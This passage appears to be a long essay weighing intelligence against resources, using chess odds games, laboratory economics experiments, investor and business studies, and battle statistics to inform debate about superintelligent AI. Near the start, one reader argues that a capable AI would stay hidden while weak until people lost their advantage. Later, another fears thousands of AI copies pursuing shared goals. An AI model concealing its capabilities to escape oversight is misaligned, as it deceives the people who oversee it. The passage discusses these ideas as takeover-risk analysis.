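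Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this more exactly in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*. They say that Carlsen being smarter at chess partly means that he can win with fewer pieces, and that the larger the gap in ability, the more pieces he can give up. They add that when a much stronger player makes a move that looks like a mistake, a weaker player should doubt their own analysis. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a superintelligence missing something that people can see.

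Miles's comparison is weak, titotal argues, because an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster or Stockfish. The reasoning that implies the amateur will lose with equal material also implies a loss with the extra queen, but titotal won nine games out of ten. In titotal's view, there will always be some difference in resources that no amount of intelligence can make up for. People might have such an advantage if they discovered a hostile AI system early, and they might also be able to defeat it with the help of a less intelligent system that they could control.

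Later results have undermined titotal's example more than the principle. Even the early version of Leela, playing without a queen, had a Lichess rapid level of about 1800, while titotal's rapid rating was 1600. Kaufman, who was once rated about 2400 and is now 78, says he generally loses to the later version at blitz but wins with more time. Stockfish was far better than any human at ordinary chess, but its failure without a queen showed the limits of one way of playing and was a poor test of what a strong player could do at that handicap. Better methods moved the break-even point a long way under the same rules.

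Yudkowsky and Soares's account also allows for a gap in resources that skill can't close, since it makes the number of pieces depend on the difference in ability. Their point about mistakes doesn't rule out such a gap, because a side with a large enough lead can win without understanding its opponent better than the opponent understands it. To win with an extra queen, titotal only needed to exchange pieces and avoid serious blunders, not find flaws in Stockfish's plans. The winners in Jerusalem likewise simplified the position into a winning endgame.

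The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large people's lead is and whether they would still have it when the conflict began. One reader objected that titotal's scenario depends on catching the AI system early, which is itself a contest of intelligence. The reader argued that a capable system would stay hidden while it was weak, so the conflict would begin only after people had lost the advantage that the extra queen represents.

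Chess may understate what intelligence can do, because neither side can hide its pieces, recruit the other's or invent new ones. The players also take turns, so the faster thinker can't make three moves while the other makes one. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, and expects that people would need a far larger advantage than the 30 per cent a queen provides.

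Odds games may also overstate how far intelligence can make up for fewer resources. A chess engine sees the whole board, knows every rule and has pieces that always go where it sends them, so it faces none of the friction that Clausewitz described. The side with more material also has to play under conditions that suit the engine, making one move at a time and often with only a few minutes on the clock, and it cannot bring in more pieces if the position becomes dangerous. In a real conflict, resources could be far more unequal than in any odds game. titotal imagines the world's armies facing a system that still depends on people for electricity and computers, and doubts that the system could "outthink a missile".

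In chess, the engine also benefits from practice. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of games against a good imitation of its opponents, at little expense and with no harm from losing. A general can rehearse parts of a campaign, but the enemy's decisions are much harder to imitate, and the general usually can't try again from the same starting position.

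## Laboratory games between players of measured ability

A chess rating measures playing skill whatever its source, so a match at odds can't show how much of the stronger player's advantage comes from general reasoning ability and how much from practice. Economists have tried to isolate cognitive ability by giving people a reasoning test, teaching them an unfamiliar game and letting them play it for money with equal resources. Most of the players are university students, who probably differ less in ability than the general population. A small gap in earnings between high and low scorers therefore doesn't mean that ability matters little in general.

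### Ten rounds of number guessing

Gill and Prowse (2015), in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test of 60 visual puzzles. They split the students in each session into a top and a bottom half by score, and the two halves differed by an average of seven correct answers.

The students then played a version of the number-guessing game in groups of three. Each named a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and its members saw each other's choices after every round. They also knew whether each member's score was in the top or bottom half.

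Ability made almost no difference in the first round. The top half chose 42.9 on average and the bottom half 43.6, both well above the level-1 guess of 35. The gap in earnings opened as the players gained experience. The table covers the groups that mixed the two halves, and its last two columns are average earnings divided by the $6 prize.

| Rounds | Extra earnings per round for top-half players | Top-half player's average share of the prize | Bottom-half player's average share |
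|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $0.11 | 34% | 32% |
| Rounds 1–5 | $0.27 | 36% | 31% |
| Rounds 6–10 | $0.44 | 37% | 30% |
| Last round | $0.79 | 40% | 27% |

Luck could explain the gap in the first five rounds but is very unlikely to explain the gap in the last five. Over all ten rounds, top-half players earned $3.56, or about a fifth, more than bottom-half players (about $21.80 compared with $18.20), but a more able player still lost most rounds.

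In groups whose members all came from the same half, ability couldn't raise average earnings, because three able players share the same $6 as three less able ones. Ability did affect how they played. In the last two rounds, all three players chose the equilibrium number, 0, 29 per cent of the time in top-half groups, 13 per cent in bottom-half groups and 15 per cent in mixed groups.

The abler players in mixed groups often had good reason to guess above 0, since a guess of 0 can lose when the others guess higher. Over the ten rounds, the average guesses of top-half and bottom-half players in these groups differed by only 0.4, so the abler players must have earned more by choosing better numbers for particular rounds.

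Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model in which a level-0 player copies the previous round's average. Players in the top half for ability reasoned at higher levels on average, and raised their level when their opponents were abler. Players in the bottom half didn't adjust to their opponents' ability. Gill and Prowse cite a similar study by Agranov and colleagues, in which undergraduates reasoned further when they faced graduate students with experience of the game.

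The model also gives an estimate of how much each type of player lost by not reasoning at the most profitable level.

| Player | Opponents | Estimated loss over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | Top half | $4.59 |
| Top half | Mixed groups | $4.61 |
| Bottom half | Bottom half | $5.75 |
| Bottom half | Mixed groups | $7.75 |

Both halves lost money mostly by reasoning too little rather than too much. These estimates depend on the level-k model, and Gill and Prowse accept that other models might fit the choices equally well.

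Gill and Prowse also gave 270 of the students personality questionnaires and found that the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more. Cognitive ability had about a 75 per cent larger effect on choices than personality did.

Nobody can assign cognitive ability at random, so the top-half students may have had other advantages, such as having taken more mathematics courses. Gill and Prowse also paid nothing for correct answers on the Raven test, following the usual practice in psychology. Some students may have scored badly because they weren't trying, and then tried no harder in the game.

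### Solving the game and predicting the opponent

To guess well in this game, a player must understand the rules and accurately predict what others will do. Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012), in *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*, tested these two abilities separately at Middlebury College.

The experimenters used a game called Hit 15 to test reasoning alone. Two players take turns putting one, two or three chips into a basket, and whoever puts in the fifteenth chip wins. A player who brings the total to 11 can always win, because the opponent can then bring it only to 12, 13 or 14. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 7 can reach 11, and one who reaches 3 can reach 7. The first player can therefore always win by starting with three chips and then bringing the total to 7, 11 and 15, however the opponent plays.

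Carpenter and colleagues gave 64 students a 12-minute Raven test and then had them play Hit 5, Hit 10 and Hit 15 against a computer. The students moved first and earned $5 for each win. The computer made no mistakes, so a student who made a single error lost the game. The researchers then ran the same experiment with another 54 students, who had to remember a seven-digit number while they played and received $5 if they could repeat it at the end.

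| Game | Won by students with higher Raven scores | Won by students with lower Raven scores | Won by all 64 students | Won by the 54 students remembering a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit 5 | 97% | 70% | 83% | 65% |
| Hit 10 | 52% | 24% | 38% | 22% |
| Hit 15 | 51% | 21% | 36% | 20% |

The students with higher scores won 0.85 more games on average, worth $4.25 out of a possible $15. Having to remember a number reduced wins by about half a game, or roughly $2.50. This negative effect on success was larger for the high scorers than for the low scorers.

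The memory task is better evidence that thinking affects results than a comparison of test scores. The two sets of students had almost the same average Raven score, so a difference in education or motivation is less likely to explain why one did worse. The sets did differ in a few ways, such as the second having fewer first-year students. A temporary distraction also differs from lower ability. Some students may have deliberately given the number more attention than the games, since remembering it paid as much as a win.

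The same students also played a guessing game in groups of 20. Each student guessed a number from 0 to 20, and the guess closest to half the average won $25. Before choosing, students marked on a chart what they expected the other 19 to guess, so the researchers could tell whether a poor guess came from mispredicting the others or from responding badly to the prediction. A student who expected an average of 6, for example, should guess about 3.

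The actual average was 3.64. The high scorers had expected 4.42 and the low scorers 5.81. The high scorers' guesses missed the best reply to their own predictions by 0.59 on average, and the low scorers' by almost 2. The high scorers therefore predicted other people better and made better use of their predictions. Among students remembering a number, the most common mistake was to guess close to the average they expected instead of half of it.

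An earlier online survey of 422 students found a similar pattern. It included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In a guessing game with numbers from 0 to 100, students who answered all three questions correctly missed the winning number by 7.6 on average, compared with 22.4 for those who got none right. They guessed only once and had no feedback, so ability can matter from the start, even though Gill and Prowse found almost no difference in their first round.

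### Does strategic depth carry over to other games?

If some people are better strategists in general, those who reason furthest in one game should also do so in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2014) with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played ten games of two kinds and learned no results until the end.

Four of the games were "undercutting" games. In one, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the opponent by picking exactly one less than the opponent's number if that number is 4 or lower, or by picking 4 if it is higher. A level-1 player, who expects the opponent to choose at random, picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and in equilibrium both players pick 1 and receive $1 each.

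The other six were two-person guessing games in which each player has a different range and target. One player might choose a number from 100 to 500 and be paid for coming close to 0.7 times the opponent's number. The opponent chooses from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's number. A level-1 player in the first role expects the middle of the opponent's range, 600, and chooses 420. A level-2 player in that role expects a level-1 opponent to choose 390 and so chooses 273.

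Georganas and colleagues estimated each student's level and checked how often it stayed the same.

| Comparison | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level or rank in one kind of game didn't help to predict their level in the other. When the researchers compared students in pairs, the student with the higher level in the undercutting games had the lower level in the guessing games slightly more than half the time.

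Cognitive tests did little better at predicting levels. The students took a ten-question IQ quiz, a memory test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes and a bidding problem. In the undercutting games, only the eye test was related to levels. Students who did badly on it were more often at level 0 or 1, perhaps because they found it harder to imagine what an opponent was thinking. In the guessing games, only the Cognitive Reflection Test was related to levels, and students at level 2 scored higher on it than those who played at level 3 or played the equilibrium strategy.

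Earnings help explain that result. Most students played the guessing games at level 1, so level 2 was the most profitable, and reasoning further earned less. A student's level measures how far they reasoned, not how well they played. The Cognitive Reflection Test did predict earnings, measured as the average amount each student would make against all the others. With the other test scores held equal, a perfect score was associated with earning about $6.80 more across the ten games than a score of zero. None of the other four tests clearly predicted earnings.

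These results are weaker evidence against a general strategic ability than they may seem. The tests were short and their scores only weakly correlated, so they may have measured ability too roughly to reveal a moderate effect. The estimates of players' levels may also be rough. Only 14 per cent of choices in the guessing games exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0, compared with 49 per cent in an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with similar games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and first tested whether people could work out a best reply. Georganas and colleagues suggest that this training prompted more people to reason in levels, and that people otherwise use different methods in different games.

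Studies of chess players also leave it unclear how well strategic skill transfers. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had tournament players play the centipede game, in which two people take turns either to end the game or to continue so that the total prize grows. The only equilibrium is to stop immediately, which players can work out by reasoning backwards from the end, much as in Hit 15. Of the players who moved first, 69 per cent stopped at once, including every grandmaster. But when Levitt, List and Sadoff closely repeated the experiment, only 4 per cent stopped at once, and no grandmaster did.

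A player can earn more by continuing than by stopping immediately if the opponent is likely to continue too, so the grandmasters in the second study may have understood the game. De Sousa and colleagues found no relationship between chess players' Elo ratings and how likely they were to play strategically in number-guessing games.

### A market without built-in advantages

A company can make large profits because it has a patent, a good location or few competitors, so its success doesn't prove that its managers are clever. Levine, Bernard and Nagel (2017), in *Strategic Intelligence*, tried to remove those explanations by having people compete for cash in a laboratory market designed so that nobody could gain from its structure or from having better resources.

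Some people in the experiment made much more money than others, although standard economic theory predicts that competition of this kind will remove most differences in profit. If one seller charges more than a product costs to supply, for instance, another can sell it for slightly less.

Before opening the market, the researchers measured two skills in each participant and paid participants for doing well. The first was analytic skill, the ability to solve abstract problems. The second was strategic intelligence, which they define as the ability to anticipate what competitors will do and act first. Both helped explain who made the most profit, even against tough competition, and Nagel and her co-authors conclude that high performance comes from a combination of the two.

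A trader might need both analytic skill and an understanding of other buyers. Suppose a share is worth $10 but sells for $14, and enthusiastic buyers will push the price to $18 before it collapses. A trader with only analytic skill works out the true value and sells at $14. A trader who understands only the other buyers expects the price to rise, but doesn't know how far it could fall. A trader with both skills holds the share a little longer and tries to sell just before everyone else does.

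Gill and Prowse quote Ho and colleagues, who compare players in the number-guessing game to investors choosing when to sell a rising stock. Each investor wants to sell only slightly earlier than the average investor. An investor who sells as soon as the price exceeds the true value is like a player who chooses 0 in the first round.

Understanding other people also seems partly separate from general reasoning in children. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, had more than 700 children play several strategic games. Cognitive ability and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, each predicted how the children reasoned about their opponents. Older children changed their play when they learned how able an opponent was.

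The market experiment is good evidence that differences in thinking can produce differences in profit when resources are equal. Because the researchers measured the skills beforehand, participants' success in the market couldn't have affected the measurements. But the researchers didn't assign the skills, so another factor related to both skill and profit, such as experience with numbers, could explain part of the relationship.

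The experiment also can't show how large an advantage in resources would offset a given advantage in skill. To measure that, the researchers would have to give some participants more money than others.

In an opinion piece for the Wharton School, Levine went further and argued that entrepreneurs with exceptional strategic intelligence can be "spotted in advance". He gave the example of Eli Broad, who in 1956 was a 23-year-old with an accounting degree, earning $67.40 a week, and later became a billionaire. The original paper also mentions Wal-Mart and Home Depot as companies that succeeded without obvious resources. All three were already known to have succeeded, so testing whether anyone could have identified them in advance would also require knowing how many equally clever entrepreneurs failed.

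### Earning more by cooperating

In all of these games, a player could do better by outguessing other people. Intelligence can also help people make money together. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs to the player choosing the row in one version that Gill and Rosokha (2026) used in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*.

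| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **Defect** | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But cooperating can earn more if the same two people are likely to meet again. In this experiment, there was a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one, for an average of four rounds. If the partner cooperates until the player defects and then always defects, a player who always cooperates expects 4 × 48, or 192 points. A player who always defects expects 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of an average of three more, or 125.

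Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups with higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar, and had the members of each play repeated games. Intelligence had a large positive effect on long-run cooperation, so the more intelligent groups earned more without taking the extra money from other players. A contest for a fixed prize would have given both groups the same average earnings, as happened in the unmixed groups that played the number-guessing game.

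According to Gill and Rosokha, Proto and colleagues found that more intelligent players cooperated more because they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. A mistake can greatly lower both players' scores in these games. If both players intend to cooperate until the first defection, but one defects by accident in the first round, that player expects 125 points and the other 87, for a total of 212 instead of the 384 they would expect without the mistake.

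Gill and Rosokha's own experiment gives some support to this explanation. Before each of 25 repeated games, their 394 students at Purdue University chose one of ten complete strategies, which a computer then carried out so that the students could not make mistakes during play. Students with higher cognitive ability were no more likely to cooperate. However, the two experiments used different students and procedures, so mistakes may not account for the whole difference.

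Ability still affected how the students reasoned about their partners. Gill and Rosokha asked them what strategies they expected others to choose. Some expected all ten strategies to be about equally common and chose a good reply, as a level-1 player would. Others expected their partners to reason this way and chose a good reply to what such partners would do, as a level-2 player would. Abler students were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1. Gill and Rosokha could not have learned this from the students' choices alone, because either kind of reasoning can lead a person to always defect.

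The benefits of intelligence can disappear when people know how intelligent their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. Disclosure also reduced coordination in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. When the two shared options paid fairly similar amounts, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, and pairs coordinated less often.

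Cooperation between players can also be expensive for people outside the game. Two petrol stations that avoid a price war both make more money, but their customers pay higher prices. Gill and Rosokha cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which petrol station managers with higher cognitive skill charged more. Han and colleagues think this is because a manager who reasons one step further expects rivals to respond to a price cut with their own cuts, and so has less reason to lower prices.

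## Test scores and success in chess, markets, business and politics

Most players in the laboratory games were new to the game and finished it within an hour or two. Outside the laboratory, people choose which contests to enter, practise for years and often start with unequal resources. Studies of chess players, investors and politicians therefore can't isolate the effect of cognitive ability as well, but they cover contests that people care about winning.

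### Chess ratings and reasoning tests

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether good chess players are unusually intelligent. In 1927, researchers found no difference in general intelligence between eight grandmasters and non-players. Eighty years later, K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who attributed expertise largely to practice, wrote with two co-authors that there is "no correlation between IQ and expert performance" in chess and several other fields.

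In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring this one shows that cognitive ability accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill. If both are normally distributed, then of two players chosen at random, the one with higher cognitive ability is also the better chess player about 58 per cent of the time.

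The relationship was stronger among young and unranked players. The table covers fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), which Raven's matrices measure. The last column uses the same calculation as the 58 per cent figure.

| Players | Correlation | Share of variance | Better reasoner is also better at chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Adult | 0.11 | 1% | 54% |
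| Unranked | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Ranked | 0.14 | 2% | 54% |

Ericsson had predicted such a difference. He thought that experts gradually acquire methods specific to their field, which replace the general reasoning that beginners rely on. But all the adults in these studies were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The researchers also used different measures of skill, ratings for ranked players and, in all but one study, a chess test for unranked players. A test of chess problems may have more in common with a reasoning test than a tournament does. The ranked players were also closer in strength than chess players usually are, which by itself weakens a correlation.

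Among ranked players, those who reason better have a small advantage in games. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points and a correlation of 0.14 with reasoning, so a player one standard deviation better at reasoning would be rated about 21 points higher on average. Under the Elo formula, a 21-point lead gives an expected score of 53 per cent, about the same edge as the better player has in a two-player poker tournament.

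The correlation also depended on the type of test. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.35 with numerical ability, 0.19 with verbal ability and only 0.13 with visuospatial ability. Burgoyne and colleagues note that mathematics and chess both require a person to work through a sequence of steps towards a goal, which may explain the stronger correlation with numerical ability.

Scores on tests of overall IQ had an average correlation of only 0.10 with chess skill, which could be due to chance. The average covers six results and rises to 0.24 if one outlier of −0.51 is left out. The outlier came from *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, in which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied young players and looked separately at an elite group of 23. In that group, the more intelligent children tended to be weaker players, and they had also practised less.

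### How ability and practice combine

The elite children show why comparing players at one moment can mislead. A less able child can catch up by practising more, and a test score doesn't measure that practice. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues therefore followed 90 Austrian players through their careers in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (2019). They used intelligence test results, ratings from 1994 to 2016, and the number of tournament games each person played as a measure of practice.

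Both intelligence and practice were associated with higher chess ratings. More intelligent players also gained more from the same amount of practice, improving faster, reaching a higher peak and keeping more of their skill in old age. Practice alone accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in ratings and intelligence alone for 5 per cent, according to Inverse's *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*. Together, including their interaction, they accounted for about 47 per cent.

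If ability affects how much people gain from practice, the relative importance of the two changes with experience. Suppose one player gains two rating points from every game and another gains one. They are 20 points apart after 20 games and 300 points apart after 300, although their abilities have not changed. A researcher who studied them early would conclude that ability hardly matters. Gill and Prowse found a similar pattern over ten rounds of number guessing, where the more able students' advantage appeared only with experience.

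On this account, the correlation between ability and skill should grow as players gain experience, yet Burgoyne and colleagues found a weaker correlation among adults. Both findings could be right if players with less ability tend to give up competitive chess unless they make up for it in other ways. One of the findings could also be wrong.

The statistician Bruno Wiesend points out in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022) that the players in the 2019 study took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, although fluid reasoning declines with age over a period as long as 22 years. The players had also volunteered after seeing announcements at clubs and tournaments that offered them information about their intelligence. Their scores on the numerical test clustered around two values, 98 and 126, which suggests that two quite different groups had taken part.

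His main objection is that the model treated the roughly 20 ratings from each player as though they came from unrelated people. Wiesend applied the same model to 90 German players, and those who played more games a year had higher ratings. When he gave each player an individual curve, playing more games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood. He concluded that strong players choose to play more, and that the extra games do little to make them strong.

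This seriously challenges the finding about practice, but Wiesend had no intelligence scores for the German players, so he couldn't test whether abler people gain more from practice. He also emphasized that the individual curves raised the model's fit from 33 to 99 per cent. A model with a separate curve for every player will fit almost any set of ratings, so that improvement is little evidence of what causes skill. The journal that had published the original study rejected his manuscript and left the article unchanged, and he published his criticism on a chess news site.

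### Rank in a team video game

Reasoning ability correlated more strongly with success in League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* (Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.44 between players' rank in the game and their scores on a test similar to Raven's matrices. The sample was 56 experienced players, whose average age was about 20. With so few players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.60.

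A player's rank depends only on wins and losses, and nine other people affect each result, so it is surprising that one person's test score correlates with rank at all. The luck of having good or bad teammates tends to even out over hundreds of matches. However, the correlation is not adjusted for hours of play, and players with higher test scores may have played more.

Kokkinakis and colleagues also wondered whether the better players were just better at understanding other people. Like Georganas and colleagues, they tested how well players recognised emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores had no clear relationship with rank, but League of Legends players can't see each other's eyes, so the test may have missed the social skills the game does need.

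In a second study, Kokkinakis and colleagues compared players' ratings by age. In League of Legends and a similar game, Dota 2, players aged 22 to 27 did better than younger and older ones. In two shooting games, which depend more on speed and aim, the youngest players did about as well as those aged 22 to 27. Raw scores on reasoning tests also peak in the early to mid-twenties, which fits the idea that League of Legends draws on the same ability. But free time and experience also change with age, and the fall after 27 was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

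### Finnish investors

The stock market is a much larger contest, in which an investor who buys a share just before it rises gains at the seller's expense. Finland tests the intelligence of nearly every young man when he enters military service, so *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) could match two decades of scores to records of individual trades.

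Investors with high scores were better at choosing shares and timing their trades, after the researchers controlled for other factors. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. CBS News' *Being smarter means a better investing experience* explains that someone with this habit keeps selling shares that are rising. High scorers were also quicker to sell at a loss when this would reduce their taxes, a gain that comes from knowing the rules and takes nothing from other investors.

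*Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?*, an earlier version of the research from 2009, found that the shares high scorers bought earned up to 11 per cent more a year than those below-average scorers bought. The researchers controlled for wealth, age and how often people traded, so the gap doesn't simply reflect richer people having better advice.

The figure applies to new purchases and is the largest difference they found, so it overstates how much faster the high scorers grew rich. If an investor replaces a tenth of a portfolio each year and the new shares do 11 percentage points better, the whole portfolio gains only about 1.1 points that year. Still, this is some of the best evidence that test scores predict success in a real contest. The men took the test as conscripts, so later success in the market couldn't have raised their scores. The scores also come from nearly every Finnish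 man who reached draft age over about two decades, rather than from university students.

### Skill and size in the Texas electricity market

A study of electricity auctions found that companies can also differ in how well they reason about rivals. In 2001, Texas opened a wholesale market in which an operator runs an auction every hour. Each firm states how much extra power it would supply at each price. The operator finds the price at which supply meets demand and pays that price to every firm it buys from.

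A firm selling electricity can miss out on profit by asking too high a price. Suppose its plant can produce 100 megawatt-hours at $20 each and the market price is $30. If the firm asks for $25, it sells everything at $30 and makes a $1,000 profit. If it asks for $40, it sells nothing, and the grid operator may have to use a more expensive plant instead.

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues studied 12 firms in 99 of these auctions (*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, 2019). They had data on each firm's costs and its rivals' bids, so they could calculate the firm's most profitable bid and compare it with its actual bid. Researchers can rarely do this outside the laboratory because they usually see only prices, and a high price could reflect either high costs or a clever strategy.

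Most firms bid badly. Only Reliant, one of the two largest, made more than half of the extra profit available from active bidding. One small firm had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity but offered only 35, at a high price. The researchers estimated that good bidding would earn a firm between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than using the auction only to meet existing contracts. They found that neither hidden costs nor technical limits could explain the poor bids.

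They measured sophistication with the cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k reasoning. Each player in the model expects its rivals to be a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-0 firm bids only to meet its contracts. A level-1 firm expects all its rivals to be level-0 and chooses the best reply, and a level-2 firm expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 rivals.

Larger firms reasoned at higher levels, and size was the best predictor of a firm's level. Managers' education had a smaller effect. When a nuclear plant was out of service for two months, every remaining firm had more influence over the price, but only the firms with higher estimated levels changed their bids accordingly.

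This study shows how resources and skill come to go together, though it does not use test scores, and a manager's degree is at best a rough substitute for them. A trader who can raise profits by 5 per cent is worth $5 million a year to a firm earning $100 million, but only $50,000 to a firm earning $1 million. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier study of the same market, similarly concluded that the amount at stake affects whether firms are willing and able to bid strategically. Hortaçsu and colleagues contrast a firm with about 18,000 megawatts, whose trader had spent years in energy trading, with a firm of about 500 megawatts, whose trader had mostly operated the power system.

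Large firms in an electricity market like Texas's have more power plants and better strategists, so their profits can't be attributed to either alone. A contest success function lets skill and resources vary independently, but in Texas, firms with more resources usually had more skill too, because they could pay for it.

Poor strategists also survived. Firms offered about as much power in the second year of the market as in the first, and by 2005 only one firm in the study had been sold. A company with working power plants and existing contracts can apparently survive years of bad bidding. Survival may depend more on strategy where firms are less secure. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite a study by Goldfarb and Xiao of American local telephone companies, in which more sophisticated firms were more likely to survive.

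### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden, like Finland, used to test nearly all young men for military service. The assessment included a reasoning test and an interview in which a psychologist judged traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Economists have matched the results to the men's later careers.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used the scores of more than a million men. The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. Chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors, but scored about half a standard deviation higher than doctors in the psychologist's interview. More able men tended to run larger companies.

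A score in the top 17 per cent is good but not rare. Among a million men, 170,000 would score at least as well, and very few of them run a large company. High ability may help someone compete for the job, but it can't explain why that person got it instead of thousands of equally able rivals.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians with the people they represent. On average, elected politicians scored higher than losing candidates, and both groups scored higher than the general population. The psychologist's leadership ratings followed the same pattern. Politicians also scored higher than their brothers, so a privileged upbringing can't explain the whole difference.

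The comparison with losing candidates is the most useful, because both groups wanted to win and entered the same contest. Swedish voters mainly choose between party lists, and a candidate near the top is much more likely to win a seat. Much of the contest therefore takes place inside the party, among colleagues who know the candidates well, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show that voters can recognise a clever candidate.

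### Power without exceptional intelligence

The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that people who think about very capable AI confuse the two. Intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve one's goals across many kinds of situation. By that definition, Patel argues, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and Patel observes that "the physicists are not running the world".

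In Patel's view, power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, and his reasoning ability alone would not give him that power. Patel thinks games such as Go mislead people about this, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and left out most other sources of power.

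He is right that the first definition makes the question trivial, since whoever wins must then have been the more intelligent. His observation about physicists is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose cognitive ability and power were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. A person more powerful than all but one in a million people would then have an expected IQ of about 121, and about one person in 13 would score higher. The most powerful people would almost never be the most intelligent, even though intelligence had helped them.

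Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Jones thinks this is because intelligence benefits other people. Members of a more intelligent society save and cooperate more, and can build things that no individual could. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire.

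The experiments by Proto and colleagues support part of this explanation, since groups of more intelligent players cooperated more and so all earned more. But even without this benefit, averages would predict more than individual scores, because averaging over many people removes much of the luck in individual results, as it did when Potter van Loon and colleagues pooled their poker players. Wealthier countries may also have higher test scores because they can pay for better schools and food.

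One reader of Patel's essay accepted that power goes to those best placed to direct other people, but denied that this makes power separate from intelligence. The reader pointed out that a brilliant physicist may understand very little about how society is organised and what opportunities it offers. A leader may have authority but know too little science to see what it could achieve. People need both kinds of understanding, and usually several people have to pool their knowledge to get them. The reader feared that an AI system could have both at once and run as thousands of copies pursuing the same goals.

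The Swedish results give some support to the view that reasoning ability helps people gain authority, because the candidates whom parties and voters chose had higher reasoning scores than those they rejected. But the winners also did better in the psychologist's interview, and they could not govern without the votes and work of people who scored lower. Patel forecasts that companies run by AI will outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways. That would still be a victory for groups that reason well, though not for a single mind that outthinks everyone else.

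## Numbers and commanders in the statistics of battle

Historians have recorded enough battles to compare the effects of troop numbers and generalship statistically. Troop numbers are much easier to measure. Most of the generals never took a reasoning test, so researchers judge them by their results or by historians' opinions. The studies therefore assess skill in warfare, which may depend as much on experience or nerve as on cognitive ability.

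### The HERO database

In the early 1980s, the US Army hired the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), founded by the retired colonel Trevor Dupuy, to compile data on 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973. HERO's staff recorded each side's troops, weapons and losses. They also judged which side had better leadership, morale and training, and whether either had surprised the other. They scored leadership from −4 (a very strong advantage for the defender) to +4 (a very strong advantage for the attacker), and surprise from −2 to +2.

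The entries differ greatly in size. Leipzig, where Clausewitz counted 440,000 men, is one entry, and so is the fighting for a single hill in 1918. Some fighting appears twice, because the database has one entry for the first Battle of the Somme and separate entries for individual attacks within it. The 601 entries therefore contain less independent evidence than 601 separate battles would.

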